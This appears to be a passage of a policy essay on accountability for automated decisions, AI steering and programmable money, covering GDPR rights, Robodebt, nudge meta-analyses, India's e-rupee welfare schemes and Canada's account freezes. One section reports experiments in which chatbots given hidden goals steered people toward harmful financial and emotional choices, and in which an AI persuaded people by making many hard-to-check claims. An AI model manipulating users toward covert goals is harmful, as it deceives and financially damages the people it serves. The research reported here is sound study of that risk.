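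In Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her not creditworthy enough. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the court held to mean an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. It may be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result.

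Such an explanation could be very useful to a benefit recipient who switched banks to avoid a fee. She might learn that the software would not have stopped her payment if she had kept her old account, and could then show the agency why she had switched.

A company also can no longer withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. This leaves her much better off than the Swedish plaintiffs. But the Austrian case reached the Court of Justice in 2022 and wasn't decided until 2025, which is far too slow for somebody whose rent is due.

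Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect by covering decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. If the risk model flagged a recipient and an official then stopped her payment, she could ask the agency to explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only to high-risk systems and only where EU law doesn't already give her the same right. Since the high-risk rules are postponed until December 2027, it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

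None of these rights would help a woman if the wallet never showed her the electrician's course, because not showing her a prompt hardly counts as a decision that significantly affects her.

### Australia and the United States

Even if a legal person stands behind every system, legislation is sometimes needed to hold that person to account, as an Australian case shows. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered details into a computer, which produced a letter stating the sum that would settle a man's debt. He paid it, and the tax office then demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one. The man therefore had no decision he could hold the tax office to, even though the office had clearly sent the letter.

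Australia's social security law treats a computer's decision as the decision of the department's head. In July 2026 the government was still planning a general framework for automated decisions by public bodies. The plan stems from the royal commission on the Robodebt scheme, which recommended in 2023 that people have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain their automated processes in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems.

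These proposals would cover fixed rules, which the AI Act mostly leaves out, and wouldn't depend on each recipient discovering a fault herself. But they are recommendations, so an Australian claimant can't enforce them in court.

The United States has had a narrow but practical rule for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit generally has to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. She might learn that her debts were too high for her income, and could then correct a mistake or pay off some debt. Lenders that break the law can owe damages.

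The rule applies to every lender's decision, whether a clerk, a fixed formula or a learned model made it, so nobody has to argue about "solely" or about the definition of AI. But it covers only credit, so an American whose benefit payment stops has to rely on other laws.

### How the instruments compare

The case for law is stronger for decisions about money than for steering. For steering, it relies much more on auditors, ombudsmen and regulators who look for problems without waiting for a complaint. The table compares the instruments using Bovens's five parts of accountability.

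| Instrument | Actor | Forum | Duty to explain | Questioning and judgement | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | Public body | Court | Yes, once a case is under way | Lawfulness only | Quashed decision or binding order |
| Ombudsman | Mostly public bodies | Ombudsman | Yes | Fairness and lawfulness | Recommendation and publicity |
| Public audit | Public body | Audit office and parliament | Yes | Performance, controls and spending | Critical report and political pressure |
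| Impact assessment | Operator | Regulator, in some cases | In writing, before use | Limited | Regulator may intervene |
| Algorithm register | Mostly public bodies | None of its own | Publication only | None | None of its own |
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Public or private operator | Data protection authority or court | Yes, to the person affected | Yes | Orders, damages and fines, though states may spare public bodies the fines |
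| AI Act Article 5 | Provider or deployer of an AI system | Regulator or court | Yes, when a regulator investigates | Whether all the conditions are met | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, though states may spare public bodies |
| AI Act Article 86, with high-risk rules due in December 2027 | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Regulator or court | Yes, to the person affected | Yes, if she complains | Depend on national law |
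| US Regulation B | Lender | Regulator or court | Specific reasons for refusal | Yes | Damages and regulatory action |

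## How strongly AI systems can steer choices

The EU bans manipulative AI only if it materially distorts what people do, and the worry that software could influence voters or parliament is serious only if the influence is large. When Yeung warned about adaptive steering in 2017, she had no measurements of it, but researchers have since run large experiments, mostly on chatbots. AI can clearly change what people say they prefer, but there is less evidence about whether it changes what they do with their own money or what they think a year later.

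### How adaptive steering works

The simplest form of adaptive steering is an algorithm that computer scientists call a contextual bandit. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit" in a casino. A gambler facing a row of slot machines wants to find the one that pays best without losing too much on the others. Steering software has the same problem with messages, and it repeats four steps:

1. It observes a person's features, *x*, such as her age, her balance and the hour at which she opens the app.
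2. For each message *a* that it could send, it looks up the score it expects from a person with those features. The notation is E[*r* | *x*, *a*], where *r* is the score, or reward, that it records afterwards.
3. It usually sends the message with the highest expected score. Now and then it tries another, because otherwise it would never find out that the other one works better.
4. It records *r*, updates its estimate and starts again.

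The update can be a simple average. If 20 of the first 100 people in a group accepted a message, the estimate is 0.20. If the next person accepts, it rises to 21/101, or about 0.21.

Suppose the benefits wallet has three messages that urge people to save: one about emergencies, one about what other people save and one about holidays. Its million recipients fall into three equal groups, and a different message works best for each group. In each group, 20% of people respond to the best message and 8% to either of the others. If the agency sends everyone the same message, (20 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 12% respond. If it sends each group its best message, 20% respond, which is 80,000 more people.

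The software needs little data to learn this. After 300 trials of each message in each group, or 2,700 prompts in all, it can distinguish a 20% response rate from an 8% one almost without error. If it then keeps choosing messages at random one time in ten, the response rate drops only from 20% to 19.2%.

But the gain depends on two assumptions. The software has to identify each person's group correctly. If it does so only 60% of the time, the rate falls to 15.2%. The groups also have to differ a lot, because their differences limit what matching can add. If each group responded at 13% to its favourite and 11.5% to the others, perfect matching would add one percentage point, or 10,000 people.

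The operator chooses *r*, the measure of success, and this choice determines what the software learns to do. Suppose 20% of recipients make a deposit after one message, but only 8% still have the money in the account three months later. After another message, only 14% make a deposit, but 12% still have the money there three months later. The software learns to send the first message if *r* counts deposits on the day, and the second if *r* counts money still in the account after three months. The same code would learn to sell loans if *r* were the commission. An auditor who wants to know what an adaptive system is for should ask how its success is measured before reading its messages.

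### What ordinary nudges achieve

Adaptive steering can only choose among messages, so its strength also depends on how well those messages work. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. *d* is the difference between the averages of the nudged and control groups, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. At 0.43, the average person in the nudged group scores higher than about 67% of the control group, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

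But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. If ten teams test a useless nudge and only the two that find an effect by chance get published, the published average will make the nudge look effective. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several corrections. Some of the method's models estimate how much more likely positive results are to be published, and others check whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones. After correction, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

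Their title slightly overstates their overall result, which is about equally consistent with a small average effect and with none. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was real. They found strong evidence against any average effect for nudges that only provide information and for nudges about money. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

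Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for publication bias and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They stress that effects vary enormously around the average. Even if publication bias is severe, some nudges may work very well while others do nothing or backfire, and researchers can barely predict which. Defaults, such as automatic pension enrolment, are one of the few exceptions they allow. The corrections depend on assumptions about what went unpublished, and *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) warns that wrong assumptions would produce wrong estimates.

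A better way to avoid the problem is to look at every trial an organisation ran, published or not. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos did this for two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

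In a population of a million, 1.4 percentage points is 14,000 people, so a small effect can still be worthwhile for a government. Frey and Ethayarajh cite letters that compared households' electricity use with their neighbours' and cut consumption by about 2%, and a tax campaign in the Dominican Republic that raised $193 million in 2018. But this doesn't mean that a few well-chosen words on a phone will sway most of the people who read them.

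*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether someone tells them about the nudge. This suggests that nudges can be disclosed without losing their effect, and that they are a poor way to get people to act against their own wishes.

### Software that learns to steer

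*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), by Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan, was an early demonstration that software can learn to steer people. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in simple laboratory games. They then trained a second program on the imitation, rewarding the program whenever the imitation behaved as they wanted, and used the second program on people.

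In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid out. A program decided when the payouts came, but had to assign the same number to each option. Timing alone was enough to get players to favour the target option, just as it was enough for the savings app that waited for anxious evenings. But the players had no particular reason to prefer either option, so the program did not have to overcome anything they cared about.

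Researchers still disagree about whether matching messages to individuals makes them much more effective. Akbulut and colleagues describe two conflicting results. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. In 2025 a much larger set of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg found that personalisation had only small effects and that the amount of factual information mattered more. If Hackenburg's result holds for prompts about saving, matching the wallet's prompts to individuals would add closer to one point than eight.

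Designers are building such systems anyway. The energy-saving prototype by Santilli and colleagues draws on 68 nudging strategies, and its design allows it to use signals as intimate as facial expressions. Its small trial provides little evidence on whether choosing a strategy for each user works better than sending everyone the same one.

### Chatbots with hidden goals

A chatbot can adapt to a person by answering her objections as she raises them. Sabour and colleagues tested the effect of giving such a chatbot a hidden goal. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional problems and to one of three agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral agent was meant to help. The manipulative agent earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third agent had the same goal and a list of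 manipulation tactics from psychology. All three had information about the person's personality traits.

In the financial scenarios, people chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothes shop. One option fitted the stated needs and budget. The others were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was needlessly expensive, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. The emotional scenarios were about low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work, and the bad options included self-blame and withdrawal. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

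People switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of the financial cases with the neutral agent, 61.4% with the manipulative agent, and 59.6% with the manipulative agent that had the list of tactics. In the emotional cases, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. (The financial figures come from the paper's results section and fit its effect sizes, but the abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one.) In the financial scenarios, 13% of people who talked to the manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% when the agent had the list. The list therefore didn't make the agent more effective overall, and it may have made the manipulation easier to detect.

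These differences are big, but the setting made them easy to produce. The six groups had about 39 people each. The participants were playing a role, the products had no brand names, and nobody lost money by choosing badly. Someone buying her own fitness tracker could read reviews or ask a friend, and would have more reason to.

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, or on which of two investment funds or two food supplements to choose. A third then read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to the AI, which had a hidden goal but was instructed not to invent facts or deceive. The rest talked to a version of the AI that had the same kind of goal but was instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appealing to guilt or fear, creating false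 urgency, or raising doubts about other sources.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the AI instructed to manipulate contained at least one such cue, compared with 8.8% from the AI given only the goal. A language model counted the cues. It agreed well with experts on clear cases, but its accuracy against ordinary human raters was only 57% on a set of difficult ones, so the exact rates are uncertain.

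More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy conversations, the two versions of the AI changed people's minds at statistically similar rates. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, and blaming other groups was correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the AI may have turned to guilt mainly when it was already losing the argument.

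Both experiments suggest that the hidden goal accounts for most of the chatbot's influence on people's choices. This is a problem for the EU's ban on manipulation, which applies only to systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator who searched a chatbot's replies for threats and guilt trips could clear a system that steered people almost as well without them. The regulator could learn more by asking the operator what goal it gave the chatbot and whether users knew about it.

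### Opinions move more than money

Akbulut and colleagues also asked people to commit some of a small bonus. The table combines the results from the three countries. The figures for changes of mind cover only people who initially disagreed with the side the cards or the AI promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
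| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, the share of people who changed their minds was 27 to 30 percentage points higher with the AI than with the cards, but the share who invested their bonus was only 8 to 10 points higher. Participants put the bonus into the mix of funds they had chosen, so whether they invested it partly measures their confidence in the plan. On public policy, the AI changed many more minds than the cards did, but the difference in donations was small enough to be chance, as was the difference in payments for supplements.

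The cards were also one-sided, so the table shows only how much influence the AI conversation added beyond that of biased written material, and the total influence on people may have been larger. However, some of the AI's advantage in finance may have come from people being able to ask questions about an unfamiliar subject, which is not a problem in itself.

The funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented, and British and American participants could stake at most a few pounds or dollars. Indian participants' results also differed from British and American ones on almost every measure. A company that had tested its chatbot on American investors would know little about how it affected Indian patients.

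### AI against expert persuaders

Any competent person might have changed these people's minds just as easily. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Participants weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

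The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Ordinary members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. After another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been due to chance.

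The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar limits, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

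Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

This is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. The AI offered facts and arguments, as a rational persuader should, but nobody can examine 37 claims in 14 minutes. Limiting the length and speed of replies would reduce the problem, but in the experiment it removed only about 4 of the AI's roughly 13 points. It would also annoy people who want a full answer.

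In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when a pound is at stake. The effect was much clearer than the one Akbulut and colleagues measured on donations. One likely reason is that this AI spent the whole conversation asking for money for a famous charity, while Gemini argued about a policy and people were asked afterwards to donate to an unknown group. But giving up a pound just received is very different from moving savings or voting for another party.

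### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among those who answered, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donors received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave. Hackenburg and colleagues did not register this follow-up in advance, and people who reply to a second survey may differ from those who don't.

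Most of the effect therefore wears off. But the remaining 1.9 points, ten months after a single chat with a stranger, are more than many people would have predicted and could matter in a close referendum. That would require voters to resemble people who sign up for paid studies, and somebody to get each of them to chat about the referendum for 14 minutes. Most political campaigns can't hold anyone's attention that long. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

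The benefits wallet is unusual in that recipients have to open it to see their money. It could also show them prompts repeatedly. A person who has mostly forgotten January's prompt would get another in February, and the software would have a record of how she reacted to the first. Repetition might sustain or strengthen the effect, but people might also learn to ignore the prompts, as they do with most advertising. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repetition as an open question.

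### From one conversation to a population

In these chatbot experiments, researchers gave a model a goal and let it talk to each person once or a few times. None of them tested the adaptive steering that worried Yeung, in which software learns from a whole population and adjusts its prompts to the same people for months or years. The experiments show that individual conversations can strongly influence people, but concluding that software could gain lasting control over a population requires further argument. Outside experiments, people also hear from relatives, newspapers and rival companies' software, all of which may push them the other way.

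The experiments may also understate the danger. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions to protect them, but these may be the people a manipulative agent could harm most. Ethics committees will not let researchers seriously harm participants, so no experiment of this kind can show how often AI steers people into the "significant harm" required for the EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation to apply.

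The operator of a large system could find out much more. The benefits agency could randomly assign 50,000 recipients to get the same plain message every time and 50,000 others to get adaptive prompts, then compare the two groups' savings and debts after a year. With groups that size, it could detect a difference of one percentage point in the share of people who saved. Many companies routinely run such comparisons to improve their products, so they may already know how strongly they steer users. An auditor or regulator with the power to demand records could ask for the results.

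## What control over money adds to influence over choices

The benefits agency already knows what happens when it stops a payment, but it would need a large trial to find out whether its adaptive prompts change how much people save. Even the most persuasive chatbots left many people unmoved, while a blocked card fails for everyone who carries one, no matter how stubborn or well informed they are.

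### Why a blocked payment is harder to resist

A woman who gets a prompt about saving can delete it or ask her brother what he thinks. If the agency stops paying her $650, she can't ignore that, and she still won't have the money even if she knows why it was stopped.

A prompt also has no effect until she acts on it, so she has time to object, but a stopped payment has usually taken effect before she hears about it. If she has $200 left and spends $25 a day, she runs out after eight days. If an appeal takes eight weeks, she has nothing for the other 48 days, and the back payment at the end won't reverse an eviction.

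People need money to contest a decision, at least for a phone and a bus fare. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the United States Supreme Court reasoned that having to concentrate on finding food and shelter makes it harder for people who lose their welfare payments to argue with the welfare office. It held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off welfare. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits, partly because people don't have to be poor to receive them.

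### Food money that buys only food

Purpose-bound money reaches the person, but some payments with it fail. Analysts say only China and India have such money at scale in a central bank currency, according to *India's digital currency push targets its leaky welfare system*, a Reuters report in The Economic Times. India's version is the digital rupee, or e-rupee, which the central bank issues and people hold in a phone wallet. Whoever funds a payment can attach conditions to it, such as an expiry date, a location, a category of merchant or a particular merchant's payment address (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). The app shows the holder any conditions.

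In August 2026 the government began using e-rupees for food subsidies in Chandigarh, a city that had paid them in cash since 2015. The scheme works as follows:

1. A household registers a wallet and links it to Aadhaar, India's national identity number.
2. Each month the government credits the wallet with 186 rupees (about $2) per person, in place of 5 kg of grain.
3. A member of the household goes to an authorised shop, scans its code and pays for permitted food, such as flour, rice or pulses.
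4. The payment goes through only if it meets the conditions. She can't move the money to a bank account or withdraw it as cash.
5. Whatever she hasn't spent expires. In the pilot phase the limit was one month, though officials told The Tribune's *Centre set to roll out digital food subsidy pilot programme in Chandigarh* that they could extend it to three.

Fixed rules control these payments, and officials decide who belongs on the list. The scheme needs no learned model.

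Sanjeev Chopra, the senior official in India's food ministry, makes the case for the e-rupee in Hindustan Times' *Towards transparent welfare spending, with digital rupee*. He argues that once cash reaches a bank account, the government can't tell whether it was spent on food. The e-rupee arrives at once and leaves a record from the treasury to the shop. He gives no figure for how much of the old cash subsidy was spent on other things.

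The restriction may change less than its supporters expect. A family of five receives 930 rupees a month. If it already spends 2,000 rupees on the permitted foods, the subsidy frees 930 rupees of its own money to spend on anything. The rule affects how much food the family buys only if it would otherwise have spent less than 930 rupees on those foods. In ETV Bharat's *चंडीगढ़ में डिजिटल रुपये से राशन* (2026), several recipients said that 700 to 900 rupees doesn't feed a family for a month. If they are typical, the rule mostly affects where and how soon recipients shop, and what the government can see of their shopping.

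The argument is stronger in Gujarat, where recipients collect free grain from ration shops, as most of India's 800 million recipients do. When a household picks up its grain, the government creates a token and uses it to pay the shopkeeper for exactly that amount. This makes it harder for a shopkeeper to sell the grain elsewhere and claim that families took it. Families lose no freedom, because they never received cash. In Chandigarh, by contrast, the e-rupee took away a choice that recipients had had for a decade.

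The schemes are still small. According to Reuters, Gujarat had enrolled about 15,000 people by April 2026 and hoped to cover 7.5 million families by June. In August, the Financial Express article *Govt to scale up use of digital currency for food subsidy disbursal* still reported a limited number of users in parts of the state. Chopra wrote in October that ten more states had begun the next phase. The Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report* (2026) confirms that several government agencies have started pilots and lists further welfare uses among the bank's goals for 2026–27.

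Few people choose e-rupees for themselves. The amount in circulation fell by 24% in the year to March 2026, to about 7.7 billion rupees. The head of Canara Bank told The New Indian Express that the biggest advantage of the programmable kind is that "you can control where the money is spent". This benefits the government or lender providing the money, but it is much less clear that it benefits the person spending it. Neha Narula, who directs the Digital Currency Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned Reuters that heavy restrictions could put people off using or saving such money.

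Individuals, as well as governments, can set conditions on money. The Reserve Bank of India now lets people send each other e-rupees that can be spent only in certain ways. A father could use this to make sure his son spends his lunch money on lunch, but a husband could also use it to decide where his wife may shop.

### Greenhouses that officials must inspect

For some farmers, restricted money is better than what they had before. Samadhan Sonawane, an onion farmer in Maharashtra, installed a drip irrigation system that cost about 103,000 rupees, more than twice what he earns in a five-month season. Under the older arrangement, a farmer bought the equipment and waited weeks or months for a refund. Now the state sends 80% of the price in e-rupees that only approved vendors can receive, so Sonawane had to find only about 20,600 rupees himself. An official told Reuters that vendors often refuse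 credit to farmers of lower social standing, and those farmers gain most from not having to ask for it. The e-rupee limits farmers more than unrestricted cash in advance would, but they had no offer of such cash.

Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state, adds inspections to the restrictions when it subsidises polyhouses, which are plastic-covered greenhouses. Two state officials describe the scheme in Mint. A polyhouse of 100 square metres costs about 200,000 rupees. The state pays 160,000 and the farmer 40,000. The money moves in three stages of roughly 70,000, 70,000 and 60,000 rupees, which add up to the full cost and so presumably include the farmer's share.

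At each stage the money enters a locked wallet, and the farmer assigns it to a registered vendor by scanning a code. The farmer needs a smartphone but no bank account. An inspection team then visits, takes geotagged photographs, and files a report. The software prevents the vendor from using the money until the district horticulture officer approves.

With ordinary subsidies, auditors look for fraud after the money has been paid out. This design prevents a vendor from taking the money and building nothing, but it makes honest vendors wait. The full plan covers 14,777 polyhouses, so three stages for each would require 44,331 rounds of inspection and approval. The officials worry that vendors will raise their prices to cover the delay, and propose a limit of seven days per check. Even if inspectors kept to that limit, the checks could add three weeks to every job.

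So far the state has processed 2,694 applications, and farmers have 323 finished polyhouses, equal to 12% of the applications. The state has released 32.1 million rupees, about 1% of the planned budget. These figures can't show whether the locks caused the slow start, because building takes time and some farmers may struggle to raise their 40,000 rupees. The officials themselves call for an independent evaluation.

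### Who gets left out

No independent evaluation of the e-rupee schemes seems to have appeared yet. The closest outside scrutiny is a parliamentary committee's study of the whole ration system, which *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (Joseph, 2026) summarises. The committee found that fingerprint and similar checks kept failing for elderly people and manual labourers, many shops had poor connections, and complaints were going unresolved.

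A food ministry official told the Financial Express that e-rupee coupons would spare recipients those checks at the shop. That would be an improvement for a bricklayer with worn fingertips, but to use the coupons he would still have to register his identity and keep a working phone, though a basic one is enough. Officials told The Tribune that people without phones would still get rations through the existing shops. It is unclear how this applied to Chandigarh, which had been paying cash instead of distributing grain.

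In June only about 35% of Chandigarh's recipients had linked the necessary app, according to Hindustan Times' *Chandigarh*. An official said people who didn't complete the formalities might have their subsidy suspended.

Officials also checked the list door to door. Balwan Kariwal (2026) reported for the Hindi news site Jagran that they reviewed about 85,000 ration cards, removed around 11,000 recipients they couldn't find and left some 10,000 cases pending. Many of the 11,000 may have died or moved away, but some may have been at work when the volunteer knocked. If one in ten removals was a mistake, about 1,100 people wrongly lost their food money. A woman told ETV Bharat that she had applied for her card five times and was still not on the list. One recipient was pleased that officials had removed government employees who shouldn't have been on it.

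Nationally, the committee counted 29.1 million suspect entries, including 22 million inactive cards and 560,000 people listed as over 100 years old, and recommended verifying them. It noted that the law allowed about 7.9 million more eligible people to be added. The committee wanted a proper comparison of the cash model before anyone extended it, but recommended expanding the e-rupee pilot, apparently without requiring a comparison first.

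The Reserve Bank of India says a recipient with a problem can raise it in the wallet app or call customer care. This may work for a failed transfer, but the bank that runs the wallet can't put a woman back on the ration list or make a horticulture officer visit a greenhouse. Recipients therefore have to know which organisation made a decision before they can challenge it.

AI has a modest but potentially useful role here. The food minister said that an AI system phones about two million ration recipients a month to ask whether they received their full 5 kg and whether the grain was good, and passes complaints to the state concerned. The calls could reveal errors without recipients having to complain first, but they reach only people still on the list.

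### Frozen accounts in Canada

India's schemes restrict money that the state is giving away. In 2022 Canada's government blocked money that people already had.

Truck drivers and others protesting against pandemic rules had blockaded central Ottawa and several border crossings. On 14 February the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act. The next day it ordered banks and other financial firms to stop dealing with anyone involved in the blockades, including people who funded them. Firms needed no court order, and those that acted in good faith were protected from lawsuits. The federal police supplied names, but banks also had to work out for themselves which customers the order covered. They froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The government revoked the emergency on 23 February.

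Ministers made the rule, and the police and banks applied it to individuals. There is no sign that a learned model chose the targets. The rule was meant to make protesters go home by controlling their money. It worked on people who would have ignored any number of text messages, but it also affected spouses with joint accounts.

Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold for declaring an emergency. He criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their money back once they had left the protests. But in January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable, and that the financial order had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026.

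The financial order lasted eight days, and the first court judgment on it came nearly two years later. The ruling may restrain a future government, but it was too late to help anyone who couldn't buy groceries in February 2022.

### Account closures and risk flags

Canada's government had to declare an emergency to freeze accounts, but a bank can often close one simply by ending a contract.

Many account closures begin with checks for money laundering. Software compares each customer's transactions with written rules or scores them with a learned model. For example, a restaurant owner in the United States who deposits $9,000 in cash every Friday may trigger an alert, because banks must report cash deposits above $10,000 and criminals try to stay below that amount. An analyst then either dismisses the alert or sends the authorities a confidential report. After one or more reports, the bank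 may decide that the customer isn't worth the risk. A person usually makes that decision, but only about customers the software has flagged.

The restaurant owner may never learn any of this, because American banks are not allowed to tell a customer that they have filed such a report, and in Britain tipping off a suspect can be a crime. Like the secrecy around signs of benefit fraud, this secrecy hinders criminals but also prevents an innocent customer from explaining, for example, that her restaurant is busy on Thursdays.

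The innovation arm of India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, developed MuleHunter.ai, which estimates how likely it is that criminals are using an account to move stolen money. By March 2026, 26 banks had adopted it. The Reserve Bank says that each bank decides what to do about a high score after its own checks. The same score would affect a customer very differently if her bank asked her about a strange payment than if it blocked her account first and asked afterwards.

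Some disputed account closures start with a human decision rather than software. In 2023 the private bank Coutts closed the accounts of the British politician Nigel Farage. Internal documents he obtained through a data protection request showed that a committee had discussed his political views as well as the bank's commercial reasons. The head of its parent company, NatWest, resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with a journalist. Britain has since required banks to explain closures and to give 90 days' notice instead of two months, for contracts made from 28 April 2026. But the rules contain exceptions for suspected serious crime, so a customer whom a fraud model has wrongly flagged may get less protection than one whose bank objects to their political views.

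### Britain's powers over accounts

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gives Britain's welfare department two separate powers over bank accounts.

The department can require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify. For Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, one such sign is savings above £16,000, the usual limit. Banks report details of the matching accounts but not lists of transactions. The search applies a fixed rule and needs no AI, but it can still flag the wrong people, such as a woman holding £17,000 for her late mother's estate. Ministers have said that an official will examine each case before anyone changes a benefit, so whether she keeps her payment will depend largely on whether that official asks her about the money.

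The department can also order a bank, without first going to court, to take money from the account of someone who owes it a debt. It can use this power on people who have left the benefit system and don't pay tax through an employer's payroll, since it already has ways to collect from everyone else. It must judge what they can afford from their bank statements, tell them what it intends to do and let them object. They can ask for a review and appeal to a tribunal.

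These steps make the power much less dangerous than a freeze without warning, provided that letters reach the right address and someone reads the objections. The debt must also be real, which is risky to assume because people in other countries have received demands for benefit debts they did not owe.

### China's blacklists

China's social credit system is a loose collection of records and lists, and much of it concerns businesses. It has no single national score for each citizen, although many people outside China believe that the government assigns one and punishes those who score badly. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, described the system in 2022 as fragmented, with little digital technology.

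The belief probably grew out of experiments by cities and companies. Some cities gave residents points and published lists of what would raise or lower them. Companies ran voluntary schemes, such as Sesame Credit, which offered people with high scores easier loans and discounts on shared bicycles. In 2019 the central government told cities not to punish anyone for a low score, and the city schemes then either offered only rewards or disappeared.

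The harshest part of the system is a public blacklist, which doesn't depend on a score. The Supreme People's Court has kept it since 2013, when it began with about 32,000 names. Courts follow written rules to add people and companies that can pay what a court has ordered but don't. People on the list can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets, for instance.

China's debtor blacklist is a serious power over how people spend their money, but unlike with a secret score, a debtor can know why he is on the list and how to get off it, and a court has already heard his debt case. How much that protects him depends on the courts, which in China answer to the Communist Party. Points schemes like those in Chinese cities are much closer than the blacklist to what the EU's ban on social scoring is meant to prevent.

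### What central banks have promised

The European Central Bank has said that a digital euro would never be programmable money, meaning money that works only in certain places, at certain times or for certain purchases. It would let users set up conditional payments themselves, such as paying a seller automatically when a parcel arrives. The European Commission's 2023 draft law would make the ban on programmable money binding.

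In January 2024 the Bank of England and the British Treasury likewise promised that neither would program a digital pound, and that legislation would guarantee this before any launch. Private companies could still offer programmable features to users who agreed to them. According to the Bank of England's *Digital pound news*, the Bank will announce in 2026 whether it will go ahead with the digital pound.

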